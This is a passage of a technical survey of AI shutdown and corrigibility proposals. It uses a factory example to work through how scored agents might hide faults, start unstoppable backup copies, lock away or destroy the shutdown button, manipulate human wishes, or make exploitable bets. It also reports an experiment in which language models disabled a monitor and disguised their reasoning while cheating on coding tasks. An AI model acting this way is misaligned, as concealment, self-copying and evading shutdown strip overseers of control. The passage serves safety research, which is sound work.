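An AI built this way ignores a hand moving towards the button and stops only when the button goes down. It makes no special effort to press the button, but if someone leaves the button on the floor, it won't avoid stepping on it. Even on the night the owner plans to close the factory, the AI gives half its weight to the factory staying open, so it may start the two-day batch. Its author later marked the design as obsolete because the AI would make bad side bets about whether anyone will press the button, which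 is the first of Taylor's two problems.

### Bad bets

People press shutdown buttons because they want a shutdown. But when the die lands on *a* or *b*, the human's choice doesn't affect the button, so in all the worlds that count towards the score, the button's state is not evidence of what the human wants. The agent will therefore accept bets that make sense only if the button's state is uninformative in every world.

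Suppose the agent has reported the fault, so the human wants a shutdown with probability 0.5. A trader offers the agent a contract that costs one unit of output and pays four if the human wants a shutdown but the button stays up. Under do(H = 1), the human wants a shutdown half the time, so the contract is worth 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1, and buying it raises the score of Report from 5 to 5.5. In reality, a human who wants a shutdown presses the button, so the contract never pays. Buying it reduces the factory's output from 10 to 9 whenever the factory stays open, and a trader who sold the agent ten of these contracts would take all 10 units.

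The agent can make this bet without believing anything false, which is another case of the effective disbelief that Armstrong and O'Rourke describe. The loss may be tolerable for an agent that rarely trades, but anyone who understands the design can take resources from one that trades often.

### When the button fails and the human resists

Taylor's second problem is more serious because it gives the agent an incentive to manipulate humans again. Under do(H = 1), some humans want a shutdown, press the button and find that nothing happens. They are likely to try something else, such as the bombs in Taylor's example. Their attempts lower R^N in exactly the worlds where the agent counts R^N, so the agent gains by making sure that humans never want to stop it, or can't stop it by other means.

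Suppose a human who wanted a shutdown and didn't get one resists, costing the factory 6 units of output. After an honest report, the human wants a shutdown half the time, so average output under do(H = 1) falls from 10 to 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 7. After concealment, the human wants one only a tenth of the time, so it falls from 9 to 9 − 0.1 × 6 = 8.4. At equal weights, Report now scores 3.5 and Conceal 4.2, so the agent hides the fault.

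Concealment becomes the better choice once resistance causes a loss of more than 2.5 units. If resistance always stops the factory and wipes out all its output, Report scores 2.5 and Conceal 4.05, exactly half the scores an ordinary maximiser gives them. In that case, the intervention does not reduce the agent's incentive to hide the fault. It protects the button from manipulation, but if humans can always stop the agent in some other way, whether they want to stop it matters as much as before.

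The other half of the score may have the opposite problem. Under do(H = 0), some humans who wanted the factory to stay open find it stopped and may restart it. If R^S counts a restart as a failure to shut down, the agent gains by making humans *want* a shutdown. The two effects could cancel, but a designer has no reason to expect that they will.

Conditioning on the human's real decision avoids resistance. If the human lets the agent continue, then (barring accidents) the human didn't want a shutdown and has no reason to resist. The same fact makes the trader's contract worthless to an agent that conditions on H = 1. So methods that keep the correlation between the human's decision and everything that led to it have the lottery problem, while methods that remove it lead to bad bets and resistance.

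The designer could tell people not to resist if the button fails. Taylor considers this brittle and unrealistic. People who complied would also give up their last means of stopping the agent when they most need it. Taylor traces both problems to a score that ignores nearly all the probability, and suggests looking for a method that doesn't use this kind of counterfactual, without being sure that one exists. Alternatively, the designer could keep the intervention but apply it to what the human wants.

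### Two subagents that can each veto

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) keeps Taylor's two interventions but drops the fixed weight. Its proposed AI contains two subagents, each using everything the AI has observed. One maximises E[R^N | do(H = 1)] and the other maximises E[R^S | do(H = 0)]. The AI takes an action only if both subagents agree to it, and otherwise takes a default action.

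The subagents can also make binding contracts with each other. Each acts as if the button were certain to end up in its favour, so each will bet all its influence on that outcome. Once the button's state is known, the subagent that was right takes full control, so the AI shuts down after a press and otherwise pursues R^N.

The veto gives stronger protection against incorrigible copies than a fixed weight does. A large enough gain in R^N can outweigh any fixed penalty, so at equal weights Backup would beat Report if its output rose above 30. But if Report is the default action, the shutdown subagent gets 0 from Report and −20 from Backup, so it vetoes Backup no matter how much the copy would produce. Wentworth and Lorell claim more generally that the first action must be at least as good as the default by both utilities.

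This makes the choice of default important. If the default is to do nothing, which seems the safest, and the shutdown subagent can't improve on it, that subagent may veto everything else. Wentworth and Lorell therefore assume that the default is not the best outcome for either subagent. The factory breaks this assumption because R^S is never above 0 and a factory that does nothing already achieves 0. The shutdown subagent therefore loses nothing by keeping the factory idle.

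If people can press the button at any time, the proposal uses one subagent for each possible time of the first press, and one for the case in which nobody ever presses it. A commenter objected that a subagent certain of shutdown at the second step might veto any investment that pays off at the third. The reply was that this depends on how that subagent's utility function values the investment, which the designer can choose.

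They also leave open how the subagents bargain. *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*, a follow-up post, tries a standard solution from game theory, in which the parties choose the option that maximises the product of their utilities. It sets the shutdown utility to 1 if the AI stops after a press, 0 if it doesn't, and a constant c if there is no press. The expected product still contains the probability of a press, so the AI has a reason to change that probability unless both outcomes are worth the same. In the factory, a stopped plant produces nothing, so Report scores 5c and Conceal 8.1c, which is the same ranking an ordinary maximiser would give.

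The post doesn't present this as a refutation, because the calculation leaves out the interventions. With them restored, if R^S becomes 1 for a complete shutdown and 0 otherwise, and the two *interventional* expectations are multiplied, Report scores 10, Conceal 9, Backup 0 and Lottery 1. The probability of a press no longer appears in the calculation. The interventions, not the bargaining, remove the incentive to influence the button.

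Both of Taylor's problems remain. The first objection in the discussion of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* was that the AI would bet as if the button were independent of the human pressing it, and could lose money to anyone with more ordinary beliefs. One suggested patch adds a third subagent that doesn't care what the AI does and only tries to make money in the AI's internal betting market, using the unedited model of the world. Its trades should make the AI's odds realistic again. Nobody in the discussion had a good argument about whether the patch would also give the AI a reason to influence the button again. Wentworth and Lorell already call non-manipulation the least certain of their claims, because bets with outsiders might create such a reason.

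Resistance causes the same problem as before. If the factory loses 6 units to it, the R^N subagent values Report at 7 and Conceal at 8.4. The factory stops completely either way, so the shutdown subagent gets 0 from both actions and has no reason to veto Conceal. A veto helps only when the two actions differ in how well the AI can shut down, and hiding a fault doesn't affect that.

The subagents also don't protect people's access to the button. Wentworth confirmed in the comments that the shutdown subagent wouldn't veto the button's removal, because it expects a press whatever happens upstream. Another commenter pointed out that both subagents depend entirely on reading the button correctly. They might therefore agree to put it in a high-security vault full of sensors, where no human could block the view, cut the wires, or press the button.

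### An agent that could refuse but is paid to accept

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) replaces the imaginary mechanism that holds the button up with a real ability for the agent to refuse. The method covers any change to the agent's goal that people send through a designated channel, and it treats shutdown as one such change.

1. Every action comes in two versions. In one the agent refuses any update that arrives while it acts, and in the other it accepts.
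2. The agent estimates how much long-run reward each action would earn under its original goal *if it refused*. Call this Q(action, refuse).
3. When the agent chooses an action, it immediately receives Q(action, refuse), whichever version it chose, plus a small bonus δ if it chose to accept.
4. The agent cares only about this immediate payment and gives no weight to later ones.

The first step is meant to make sabotage pointless. In Hudson's example, an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere in the room disables the tile. An agent that can refuse the request without penalty gains nothing from the detour to the button, so going straight to the target has the highest Q. The bonus then makes the agent go straight there and accept any request on the way. According to a footnote, the agent may still take actions that prevent updates if they carry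 no penalty, so the designer has to ensure that disrupting the channel carries at least a slight one.

Hudson proves that if the original goal doesn't value its own survival for its own sake, the new goal is corrigible, meaning that guaranteeing the agent's goal would survive updates never changes which actions are best. If the same action also has the same effects whichever goal the agent holds, then until the first update request, an agent with the new goal does as well by the original goal as an agent that still has the original goal. The latter agent intends to refuse the update, so the theorem doesn't show that the first actions are sensible for an agent that will accept it.

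The factory scores are 10 + δ for Report, 9 + δ for Conceal, 11 + δ for Backup and 1 + δ for Lottery. Backup scores highest because an agent that evaluates every option as if it will refuse counts no harm from a copy that can't be stopped.

Hudson's extension for this lets the agent refuse updates to any agents it creates, and subtracts a penalty from every action that creates an agent without the same kind of corrigible goal. The penalty must be larger than the whole range of the original values, which in the factory is 11 − 1 = 10. That puts Backup below Lottery and makes Report the best action. But the extension requires a list of the actions to penalize, and Hudson leaves it to later work to fully define what creates a new agent. Hudson suggests that in the short term the list could cover actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

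Hudson's agent would still make bad bets, but different ones. It doesn't separate the human's wish from the request, so it would turn down the trader's contract about a human who wants a shutdown but doesn't ask for one. But it would buy a contract that pays four units if the human asks for a shutdown and the factory keeps running. If the agent refused the request, this would happen half the time, so the contract adds one unit to Q. But the agent will accept the request, so the contract will never pay.

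Resistance is a problem whenever refusing leads to a loss. If a human whose request the agent refused would make the factory lose 6 units by other means, Q is 7 for Report and 8.4 for Conceal, so the agent hides the fault. Hudson's assumption that refusal causes no loss rules this out. That assumption is plausible for a software update in a controlled training environment, but much less plausible when people have just seen a powerful agent ignore an order to stop.

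One of Hudson's experiments comes close to this case. An agent moves around a small grid towards a goal and may have to cross two tiles, each of which has a 90 per cent chance of shutting it down. Only one tile is a designated shutdown channel, and each tile has a button that disables it. Hudson wants the agent to disable the undesignated tile and accept shutdown requests from the designated one. Taylor's humans with bombs are an undesignated channel, so an agent that learned to do this would have a reason to stop them.

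Hudson trained 64 agents of each of five types. With only the designated tile active, 92 per cent of the agents with the transformed goal accepted a shutdown, which is about the maximum possible because the tile doesn't always send a request. Ordinary agents refused in 86 per cent of runs. Agents that could not refuse pressed the disabling button in 80 per cent of runs, which supports the argument for letting the agent refuse.

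Agents can't learn what refusing shutdown would earn them unless some of them refuse, so Hudson first trained the agents on 512 episodes in which they took only actions that refuse it. This is harmless in a small grid, but with a capable agent the designer would need some other way to learn what happens after a refusal.

A second test used three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The prompt included a warning that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt also explained how to disable the monitor, the models did so 73 per cent of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, they disabled it 1 per cent of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. They still cheated about 92 per cent of the time, which is consistent with a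 method that leaves the original goal alone and removes only the reason to avoid shutdown. But the test didn't include a comparison in which models were plainly instructed to leave the monitor alone, so it can't show whether the scoring rule caused the change or whether any prompt asking the models to accept shutdown would have had the same effect.

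## Setting the human's wish instead of the button

When the score sets only the button, people may still want the opposite of what the button does, and this mismatch gives the agent a reason to hide faults. *Stop button* (2021), by a forum user writing as tailcalled, instead sets whether the human wants to press the button. Everything after that happens naturally, so people press the button if they want to and otherwise leave it alone.

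The proposed utility function is

U = B_s + V_f.

B is 1 if the button goes down and the AI then shuts down, within a minute for example, and 0 otherwise. V is the AI's original, unsafe goal. The subscript s means the value a variable would have if a human tried to press the button, and f means its value if no human tried. To calculate these, the AI simulates the world with its own causal model. It holds one variable, W, which represents the human's wish, at a chosen value, and resets it whenever the simulated events would change it. With R^N for V, R^S for B and weights of one half, this becomes

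score = ½ E[R^N | do(W = continue)] + ½ E[R^S | do(W = stop)].

The formula is the same as for causal indifference, except that it sets the human's wish instead of the button. The agent behaves as if a hidden coin flip had already determined whether it should stop or continue, and the human's wish revealed the result.

### Blocking, pressing and manipulating

tailcalled checks the design against three familiar failures. The first is blocking the button. Nobody tries to press it in the V_f half, so blocking it protects almost nothing there, and in the B_s half it prevents the shutdown that the score rewards. A weak incentive remains because an accident or an animal could press the button.

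The second is the agent pressing the button itself. That would ruin V_f and add little to B_s, since a human who wants the button pressed will normally press it. If people couldn't reach the button, the agent would gain by making it reachable.

The third is manipulation. The score holds the wish fixed, so changing people's minds about shutdown doesn't raise it. The agent also has no reason to hide bad intentions in order to avoid shutdown, though V may give it other reasons to want people's trust.

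The design has some odd side effects. A human who wants to press the button might trip on the way, so the agent gains by watching people closely and pressing it for them once it is sure they want to. It also gains by keeping people alive, because dead people can't reveal what they want, and tailcalled notes that in the worst case the agent might keep them alive in terrible conditions. The threat of shutdown gives the agent no reason to please anyone, so any concern for people's approval has to be part of V.

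An agent scored on the human's wish responds earlier than one scored on the button. It treats a hand moving towards the button as evidence that it should stop, unlike the cauldron AI in *stop buttons and causal graphs*. If the factory's owner announces a closure for tonight, the agent won't start the two-day batch, but it may shut down at once instead of waiting for the evening.

### The factory when nobody resists

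When the intervention set the button and resistance reduced output by 6 units, Conceal beat Report by 4.2 to 3.5. Under do(W = continue), nobody wants a shutdown, so nobody resists, and output is 10 after an honest report and 9 after concealment. Report now beats Conceal by 5 to 4.5, so the agent reports the fault. Backup stays at −4.5 and Lottery at 0.5, because setting the wish doesn't change the penalty for a copy or the ticket's odds.

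The opposite problem also disappears. Under do(W = stop), the people who find the factory stopped had wanted it to stop, so they don't restart it. The trader's contract, which paid when a human wanted a shutdown but the button stayed up, now pays nothing in either half of the score.

For this to work, W has to represent a wish for the agent to stop by any means. If it covers only the wish to press this particular button, a simulated human might leave the button alone and cut the power. W also has to cover everyone who could interfere. Suppose it represents only the owner, and an inspector wants the factory closed half the time after reading an honest report, but a tenth of the time under concealment. If closing the factory reduces output by 6 units, output under do(W = continue) is 7 for Report and 8.4 for Conceal, so the agent hides the fault again.

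The original definition covers everyone, since V_f assumes that *no* human tries to press the button. But tailcalled points out that, read strictly, this lets the AI run only if all of humanity agrees. The definition could instead count only one chosen person or the people nearby, but tailcalled doesn't know which option is best.

### Wishes that have ordinary causes

Nate Soares, the first author of *Corrigibility*, raised the main objections in the comments under the name So8res. In one of his scenarios, an AI is setting up equipment that will kill everyone, because V happens to require it. People are horrified and want to stop it, but the AI locks the doors to the button. It reasons that their wish has an ordinary cause, and that its score depends only on wishes imposed from outside.

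tailcalled replied that the training would prevent this. Designers would train the AI in simulations that let it act, including in ways that would horrify people, and then impose the wish to stop. A policy that locks the doors would do badly in those runs. If people already want to stop the AI, imposing the wish changes nothing, so the AI can't tell the two cases apart.

The factory example shows why this works in simple cases. Suppose the human wants a shutdown exactly when the fault is serious. The sequence "the agent reports a serious fault, then the human wants a shutdown" occurs under do(W = stop) but never under do(W = continue). A policy that ignores the human after that sequence therefore loses R^S and gains no R^N.

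But the score gives no weight to sequences that neither setting produces. If W is fixed from the start, these include a human being content for a year and then changing their mind. tailcalled first suggested switching from one imposed wish to another partway through a run. Soares objected that an AI expecting a switch would resist an early shutdown, since the wish that counts might turn out to be "continue". In reply, tailcalled counted a run as "stop" if anyone *ever* tries to press the button in it.

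Soares also suspected that the AI would frighten people to find out which half of the score applied. If they still didn't try to press the button, it could safely pursue V. tailcalled answered that frightening them would reveal nothing, because in training the imposed wish never depends on what the AI does. The original post had made this unclear by saying that some runs would begin with people reacting normally, and tailcalled corrected it.

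Soares eventually restated the idea using an AI that is certain people's desire to stop it follows a random path it can't affect. The AI pursues B if that desire ever crosses a threshold and V otherwise. Soares said he couldn't break this version in 30 seconds, which he counted as progress. He thought it had "the core of a good idea", but it didn't make him much more hopeful of a satisfying solution.

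The objection about ordinary causes therefore fails for a stop button, provided that the simulated wishes arise at realistic times and after realistic events.

### People who react to the agent

Real people's wishes do depend on what the agent does. Soares argued that a capable AI would notice this after deployment, find itself in a situation unlike any in its training, and no longer behave as the training was meant to ensure. The discovery would be especially surprising because ordinary cause and effect explains everything else the AI observes, and because its goal depends on the one exception.

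tailcalled thought a neural network could simply learn the exception, since every training run would confirm it. In a follow-up, *information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, tailcalled accepted that the objection was strong for anything beyond a stop button. The follow-up also corrects the utility function, because there are many ways and times to want a shutdown:

U = E_{s∼S}[B_s] + E_{f∼F}[V_f].

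S and F are distributions over the ways people might come to want, or not want, to stop the AI. The designer chooses both.

The follow-up's example is an AI that orders food for a meetup. Each training run secretly selects a dish and makes people talk about wanting it, so the AI learns to treat what they say as evidence of the selection. In reality, people object just after the AI suggests something they find unethical. One objection could be a coincidence, but after several the AI can work out that people are reacting to its suggestions. Their objections are then no evidence of a secret selection, so the AI has no reason to heed them.

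More training of the same kind hardly helps. Suppose an imposed objection follows a suggestion by chance one time in ten. Five in a row then occur once in 100,000 runs, so an AI that ignores people after five objections timed this way loses almost nothing in training. After deployment, five objections timed this way are normal in a single evening.

For a stop button, tailcalled still thinks the method can work, because the AI shuts down at the first sign that someone wants it to and has little time to learn that people react to it. This is only partly convincing, because an agent could run a factory for a year before anyone wants to shut it down. In that time it would see people grow worried after its mistakes and relax after its apologies, and it could learn from this that it influences them.

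The mismatch with reality also makes the agent accept bad bets again. If the trader's contract paid out when the fault is serious and nobody wants a shutdown, the agent would buy it, because the fault is still serious half the time under do(W = continue). In reality, the contract never pays, because people want a shutdown whenever the fault is serious. Soares noticed that anyone could take the AI's money by betting on whether people will want to stop it once it acts frighteningly. tailcalled described a worse case, a $100,000 bet that the AI can do something very unsafe without being shut down. The AI would accept, and would then have a financial incentive to do the unsafe thing.

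Later, tailcalled tried to keep the scored cases realistic by combining the two methods. The score first conditions on whether people really want a shutdown, then intervenes on the wish within each group. This brings back the lottery problem. After Lottery, the cases in which the human really wants to continue are the ones with a winning ticket, and they score 0.5 × 1,000 = 500, while the other group scores 0. With equal weight on the groups, Lottery scores 250 and Report scores 5.

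### Copies, restarts and false alarms

*Stop button* concedes that the AI has no reason to connect its other projects to the button. In one scenario in the paper, the AI shuts down on request but its drones go on to kill everyone, and both terms of the utility function are still high. The small chance of an accidental press even gives the AI a reason to delegate. Soares added that the AI could build a copy with no button, press its own button and let the copy pursue V.

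tailcalled replied that disconnecting the wires would lower B_s, since B requires the AI itself to shut down, but that preventing copies was outside the proposal's scope. With B in place of R^S and its penalty for a running copy, every action in the factory earns the same 0.5 for shutdown, and Backup beats Report by 6 to 5.5. tailcalled also noticed that the AI could arrange to be switched on again after shutting down. One suggested remedy subtracts a measure of the AI's impact on the world after a press, but tailcalled had not worked it out. The objection about successors survives in full, and moving the intervention to a different variable can't answer it.

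Another gap, which Charlie Steiner pointed out, is that the AI may destroy the button once it is confident that people don't want to stop it. tailcalled agreed that this could happen if the AI chooses a whole policy over a long simulated run, because it then acts on what it has learned about people's wishes. An AI that scored each action separately, always counting both possible wishes, would keep preparing for both, though tailcalled expected this to have other problems.

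Another commenter worried about false alarms. If V is large compared with B, the AI loses a lot by stopping for a faked camera image, so it may disable anything that could stop it before it is sure. In the factory, suppose B is 1 and the agent believes with probability p that the human wants a shutdown. Stopping is then worth p and continuing is worth 10(1 − p), so the agent stops only when p is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If instead R^S is −20 for continuing after a request, it stops when p is above one third.

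### Where to make the cut

An agent's behaviour affects the evidence people see. That evidence shapes their wish, which leads to a decision and then to a press of the button. A designer can intervene on any of these. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell treat the button as one example of an interface, and want an agent that generally manipulates neither the interface nor anything causally upstream of it. An intervention achieves this only if everything upstream of the variable the designer sets affects the score through that variable alone. The button fails this condition because the wish also affects the factory's output through resistance.

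| Variable set | What the agent may still gain by influencing | What the designer must be able to model |
|---|---|---|
| Button | People's wishes, if they can stop or hinder the agent in other ways | A device that holds the button up or down |
| Decision | People's wishes, if they lead to anything besides the decision, such as warning others | People who act against their own wishes |
| Wish | What people know, if it affects output in other ways | People whose wishes don't fit what they have seen |
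| Evidence | How people judge evidence, and any source of information left out of the model | Every relevant source of information and people's responses to it |

Setting the decision, unlike setting the button, gives the agent a reason to protect people's access to the button, because the agent gains by keeping the path from the decision to the button clear. If the score sets the wish, the agent also gains by keeping the path from the wish to the decision clear.

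Setting the human's wish is harder to model than setting the button. A mechanism can hold a button up, but it would be strange for a simulated human who has just read about a serious fault to feel no wish to stop the factory. tailcalled suggests using one model for physics and another for people, connected only through people's bodies, so that a designer could replace the model of people. The replacement would have to behave in ways real people do, or the AI might learn to obey only unnatural requests.

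Setting the wish also leaves other effects of knowledge in place. Suppose customers who learn about the fault cancel orders worth 3 units. An honest report then reduces output to 7 even though nobody wants a shutdown, so Report scores 3.5 and Conceal scores 4.5.

The score can instead set the evidence people see, so that their wishes fit that evidence. In one half of the score the owner reads that the fault is serious, and in the other half that the factory is sound. But the owner might stop the factory after a good report or keep it open after a bad one, so the agent gains by making the owner less cautious before the report arrives. The report also doesn't change the actual fault, so a contract that pays when a serious fault comes with a good report would look valuable. The designer still has to choose which evidence to set. One option is what the human would have seen if the agent had followed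 a default policy.

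## Using the decision the agent's own behaviour is expected to produce

With causal indifference, the designer may look for weights that match the behaviour they produce, then fix those weights. Another method builds this match into the rule for choosing the agent's behaviour.

Chris Olah had the idea of scoring an agent this way, and Jessica Taylor helped him formalise it in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016). The paper opens with the example of an AI whose reward comes from a program it could rewrite. The AI should seek reward but ignore whatever it could gain by changing the program. The same rule applies to a human's shutdown decision.

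### A rule that has to agree with itself

Let the probability distribution d describe the agent's choice of first action. The rule scores an alternative distribution d′ in three steps.

1. Draw an action A from d and let the human respond to it, which gives a decision H.
2. Draw another action A′ from d′, independently of A.
3. Calculate the utility if the agent takes A′ while an intervention sets the decision to H.

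In symbols,

v_d(d′) = E[U | do(A′), do(H)], where A ∼ d, H ∼ P(H | do(A)) and A′ ∼ d′.

The rule accepts d only if no d′ scores higher than d when both are evaluated against d. Switching to d′ does not change H in this calculation, so the agent gains nothing by swaying the human. The probabilities of H are still those that the agent's real behaviour produces. In *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, Armstrong compares this to a differential condition, in which no small change to the action improves the outcome with the distribution of the decision held fixed.

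Since d appears on both sides of the test, it isn't obvious that any distribution passes. Taylor and Olah show that at least one does, using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. They apply it to the map from each d to its best responses, the distributions that score highest against it. With a finite list of actions, the set of best responses is never empty. It is also convex, because a mixture of two best responses gets the same top score. The score changes continuously with d, so the map has a closed graph, meaning that a limit of best responses is a best response to the limiting d. By the theorem, some d is therefore among its own best responses.

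The guarantee holds only if the agent can randomise. In a commenter's example, an AI outputs 0 or 1, an opponent sees the output and copies it, and the AI scores a point only if the two differ. If the AI always outputs 0, so does the opponent, and against a fixed 0 the AI would do better with 1. The same reasoning rules out always outputting 1. Only an even chance of each leaves the AI with no better choice when the opponent's behaviour is treated as fixed. The AI's score under that assumption is 0.5, though its real utility is always 0.

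Any Nash equilibrium solver or reflective oracle can find d. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that lets agents reason about other agents with access to the same device. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, it avoids paradoxes by randomising where a definite answer would contradict itself.

In the factory, let p be the chance of a shutdown request under d.

| Action | Score | Score if the agent conceals (p = 0.1) | Score if the agent reports (p = 0.5) |
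|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 10(1 − p) | 9 | 5 |
| Conceal | 9(1 − p) | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Backup | 11(1 − p) − 20p | 7.9 | −4.5 |
| Lottery | 1 − p | 0.9 | 0.5 |

An agent that conceals the fault would score higher by reporting it, so Conceal fails the test. Backup beats Report only when p is below 1/21, or about 5 per cent, and none of the four actions brings p below 10 per cent. Report is therefore the best response to every possible d, so it is the only solution.

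The margin depends on how often the human needs to stop the agent. Suppose an honest report led to shutdown only 4 per cent of the time, and concealment led to it even less often. Backup would then score 9.76 and Report 9.6, so the agent would start the copy.

The rule still has the problem of resistance because it sets the decision by intervention. With the same loss of 6 units as before, Report scores 7(1 − p) and Conceal scores 8.4(1 − p), so only Conceal passes.

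### Working only when the human will stop it

Taylor and Olah try the rule on a ten-step game. At each step an AI can make a paperclip, press its shutdown button, destroy the button, or shut down for the rest of the game. The human presses the button once there are eight paperclips, unless the AI has destroyed it. If nobody presses the button, utility is the number of paperclips. If someone does, utility is the number of steps the AI spends shut down, including any before the press.

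No simple plan passes the test. If the AI makes paperclips at every step, the human presses the button, and given that press, the AI would have done better to shut down at the start. If it shuts down at the start, nobody presses the button, and the AI would have done better to make ten paperclips. If it destroys the button first, it makes nine paperclips and there is no press, but given that there is no press, making ten would have been better.

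The original post proposes a mixture in which the AI stops after seven paperclips half the time and after eight the other half, for a score of 5. A reply shows that this fails too. If the button has an even chance of being pressed, the AI can make eight paperclips and then look at the button. If the button is down, the AI shuts down for the last two steps, and otherwise it makes two more paperclips. This scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.

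Armstrong then worked out a corrected solution in the comments. Let n be the number of paperclips the AI plans to make before shutting down, and let it always stop if it sees that the button is down. If p is the chance of a press after the eighth step, the scores are

- 10p + (1 − 2p)n for n from 0 to 8,
- 9 − 7p for n = 9,
- 10 − 8p for n = 10.

If p is at most one half, the best plan is n = 10, but that makes a press certain, which contradicts the assumption. If p is above one half, only n = 0 and n = 10 can be best. Neither works alone, because planning for no paperclips never leads to a press and planning for ten always does. The AI must randomise between them, which it will do only if they score the same, so 10p = 10 − 8p and p = 5/9. It therefore aims for full production with probability 5/9 and shuts down immediately with probability 4/9.

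This policy scores 50/9, or about 5.6, but its real expected utility is 10/9, or about 1.1. When the AI shuts down immediately, nobody presses the button and the AI has made nothing. When it works, the human always presses the button, and the AI gets 2 for the last two steps. The score is higher than the real expected utility because it is calculated as if the press were independent of the AI's plan, although the plan determines whether the human presses.

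The AI could actually have earned 9 by destroying the button, and the rule is meant to remove that incentive. But it could also have earned 7 by making seven paperclips and stopping, without touching the button or deceiving anyone. The rule rejects this plan too, because its only advantage over making ten is that it avoids a press. A person told that eight is too many would make seven, but the AI treats staying within a known limit as another way of influencing the human's decision, so it ignores the benefit.

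### Ignoring a reliable warning

Another example from the discussion involves no manipulation. Someone tosses a fair coin and the AI sees the result. The AI makes either a staple or a paperclip, then a human presses the button if and only if the coin landed heads. The AI gets α for a paperclip followed by a press, β for a staple followed by no press, and 0 otherwise. A sensible AI would make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails.

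Nothing the AI does affects the button, so the chance of a press is one half under every policy. The score of a policy is therefore

½ · (α · P(paperclip) + β · P(staple)).

The score draws the button's state separately from the coin the AI sees, so heads is no longer evidence of a press. If α = 2 and β = 1, always making paperclips scores 1 and the sensible policy scores 0.75. In reality, the sensible policy earns 1.5 on average and always making paperclips earns 1. The AI ignores the coin whenever α and β differ, and has no reason to use it even when they are equal.

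One participant thought this was the right result, since the coin matters only through the button and the AI is supposed to disregard the button's influence. The reply was that shutdown also requires the AI to respond to evidence that the button will be pressed. People may visibly reach for a button several steps before they press it, or decide to press it because lightning has struck the AI. A well-designed AI would take either event as a sign that its goal is probably wrong and begin a safe shutdown early, without trying to affect the press. The factory agent needs the same ability on the night its owner plans to close the plant.

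Armstrong suggested a fix in the discussion of *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*. At each step, the AI would estimate the chance of the button being pressed from everything it has done and seen so far, leaving out only the action it is now considering. Just after doing something that alarms people, it would start watching the button, though it might not have expected to beforehand.

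The reply raised two difficulties. The first is that forecasting the button press requires a policy for the rest of the game as well as for the present step. Combining the repair with the fixed-point rule would supply that policy. The second, more serious difficulty is that the AI might not want to keep the repair.

The coin example shows why. Before the toss, the AI's score treats the button as independent of the coin, so updating on the coin looks like a mistake. An AI that will later update makes paperclips after heads and staples after tails, which earns 0.75 by this score, while an AI that ignores the coin earns 1. Before the toss, the AI would therefore give up to 0.25 to modify itself so that it never updates. Taylor and Olah also report that they looked for other decision rules for the ten-step game and found none that was stable in this sense.

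### Cancelling only the expected shift

Later in 2016, Armstrong proposed a correction that acts on the agent's estimate of which goal it should pursue. The agent starts out unsure which of several utilities is right and learns from what it observes. If the only candidates are R^N and R^S, the weight w that it gives to R^S describes its uncertainty. A shutdown request normally moves w to 1, and permission to continue moves it to 0.

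Armstrong calls an action biased if it changes the average value that the agent can expect w to have afterwards. The correction shifts every possible later value by the same amount, so that the average stays where it was:

corrected next w = ordinary next w + (corrected current w − expected ordinary next w).

Suppose w is 0.5 and the agent flatters the human, so that w will then be 0.2 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average has fallen to 0.4, so the correction adds 0.1 and the possible values become 0.3 and 0.7. The agent still learns something from what the human says, but after the correction the flattery has no effect on the average.

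A large shift can push the weight outside the range from 0 to 1. If the factory agent starts at 0.5 and conceals the fault, the chance of a request falls to 0.1 and the correction is 0.4. A request would then give a weight of 1.4 to R^S and −0.4 to R^N, so the agent would prefer less output. Armstrong notes that an agent could still maximise such a mixture consistently, but his main proposal is to use the values closest to the shifted ones that stay in range and keep the right average. After concealment, w is 1 if the human requests shutdown and 4/9 if not, so the average is still 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.5.

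The factory agent now has a good reason not to conceal the fault. If the human lets it continue, it still gives R^S a weight of 4/9. Suppose R^S counts carrying on as −20, the same as leaving a copy running. Carrying on is then worth 5/9 × 9 − 4/9 × 20, or about −3.9, so the agent prefers to stop. It therefore stops whether the human lets it continue or asks it to stop, which lowers the score for Conceal to 0. Report needs no correction and scores 5, and Backup stays at −4.5.

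Armstrong checks the lottery problem with a ticket that has one chance in a million of winning. The agent arranges for the human to choose R₀ if the ticket wins and R₁ if it loses, having started with equal weights on both. After a win it pursues R₀ alone. After a loss it doesn't pursue R₁ alone, but a mixture with weight

(1 − 2 × 10⁻⁶) / (2(1 − 10⁻⁶)) ≈ 0.4999995

on R₀ and the rest on R₁. The average weight on R₀ is still exactly one half, and the agent expects to win no more often than it really will. In the factory, Lottery keeps its ordinary score of 1. Armstrong adds that the agent's bets are accurate, since neither its beliefs nor its behaviour treats an unlikely event as likely.

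He admits that the agent may end up pursuing something other than what the human finally asked for. For example, the concealing agent above shuts down after the human has told it to continue. Such errors accumulate over a series of biased actions. He gives two reasons for tolerating them. First, the agent usually does better when its objective matches the one people want, so it tends to avoid biased actions. Second, if it later manipulates people into agreeing with its distorted objective, on average it only undoes its own earlier manipulation, though this is weak reassurance because those people have still been manipulated twice.

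A more serious gap is that an action can be unbiased and still take the decision away from the human. Suppose the agent builds a robot that tosses a fair coin and presses the button on heads. The expected w is still 0.5, so the correction has no effect. The agent may even prefer to build the robot, because it learns its goal at once instead of waiting for the human. If knowing early raises the factory's output from 10 to 11, the robot is worth 5.5 to the agent and an honest report is worth 5.

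Armstrong recognised that his method dealt with bias, not with influence in general. The method also doesn't specify the starting value of w. When asked how to set it for a shutdown problem, he suggested using the probability of a shutdown command if the agent followed some policy chosen in advance.

### Treating everyone else's decisions as fixed

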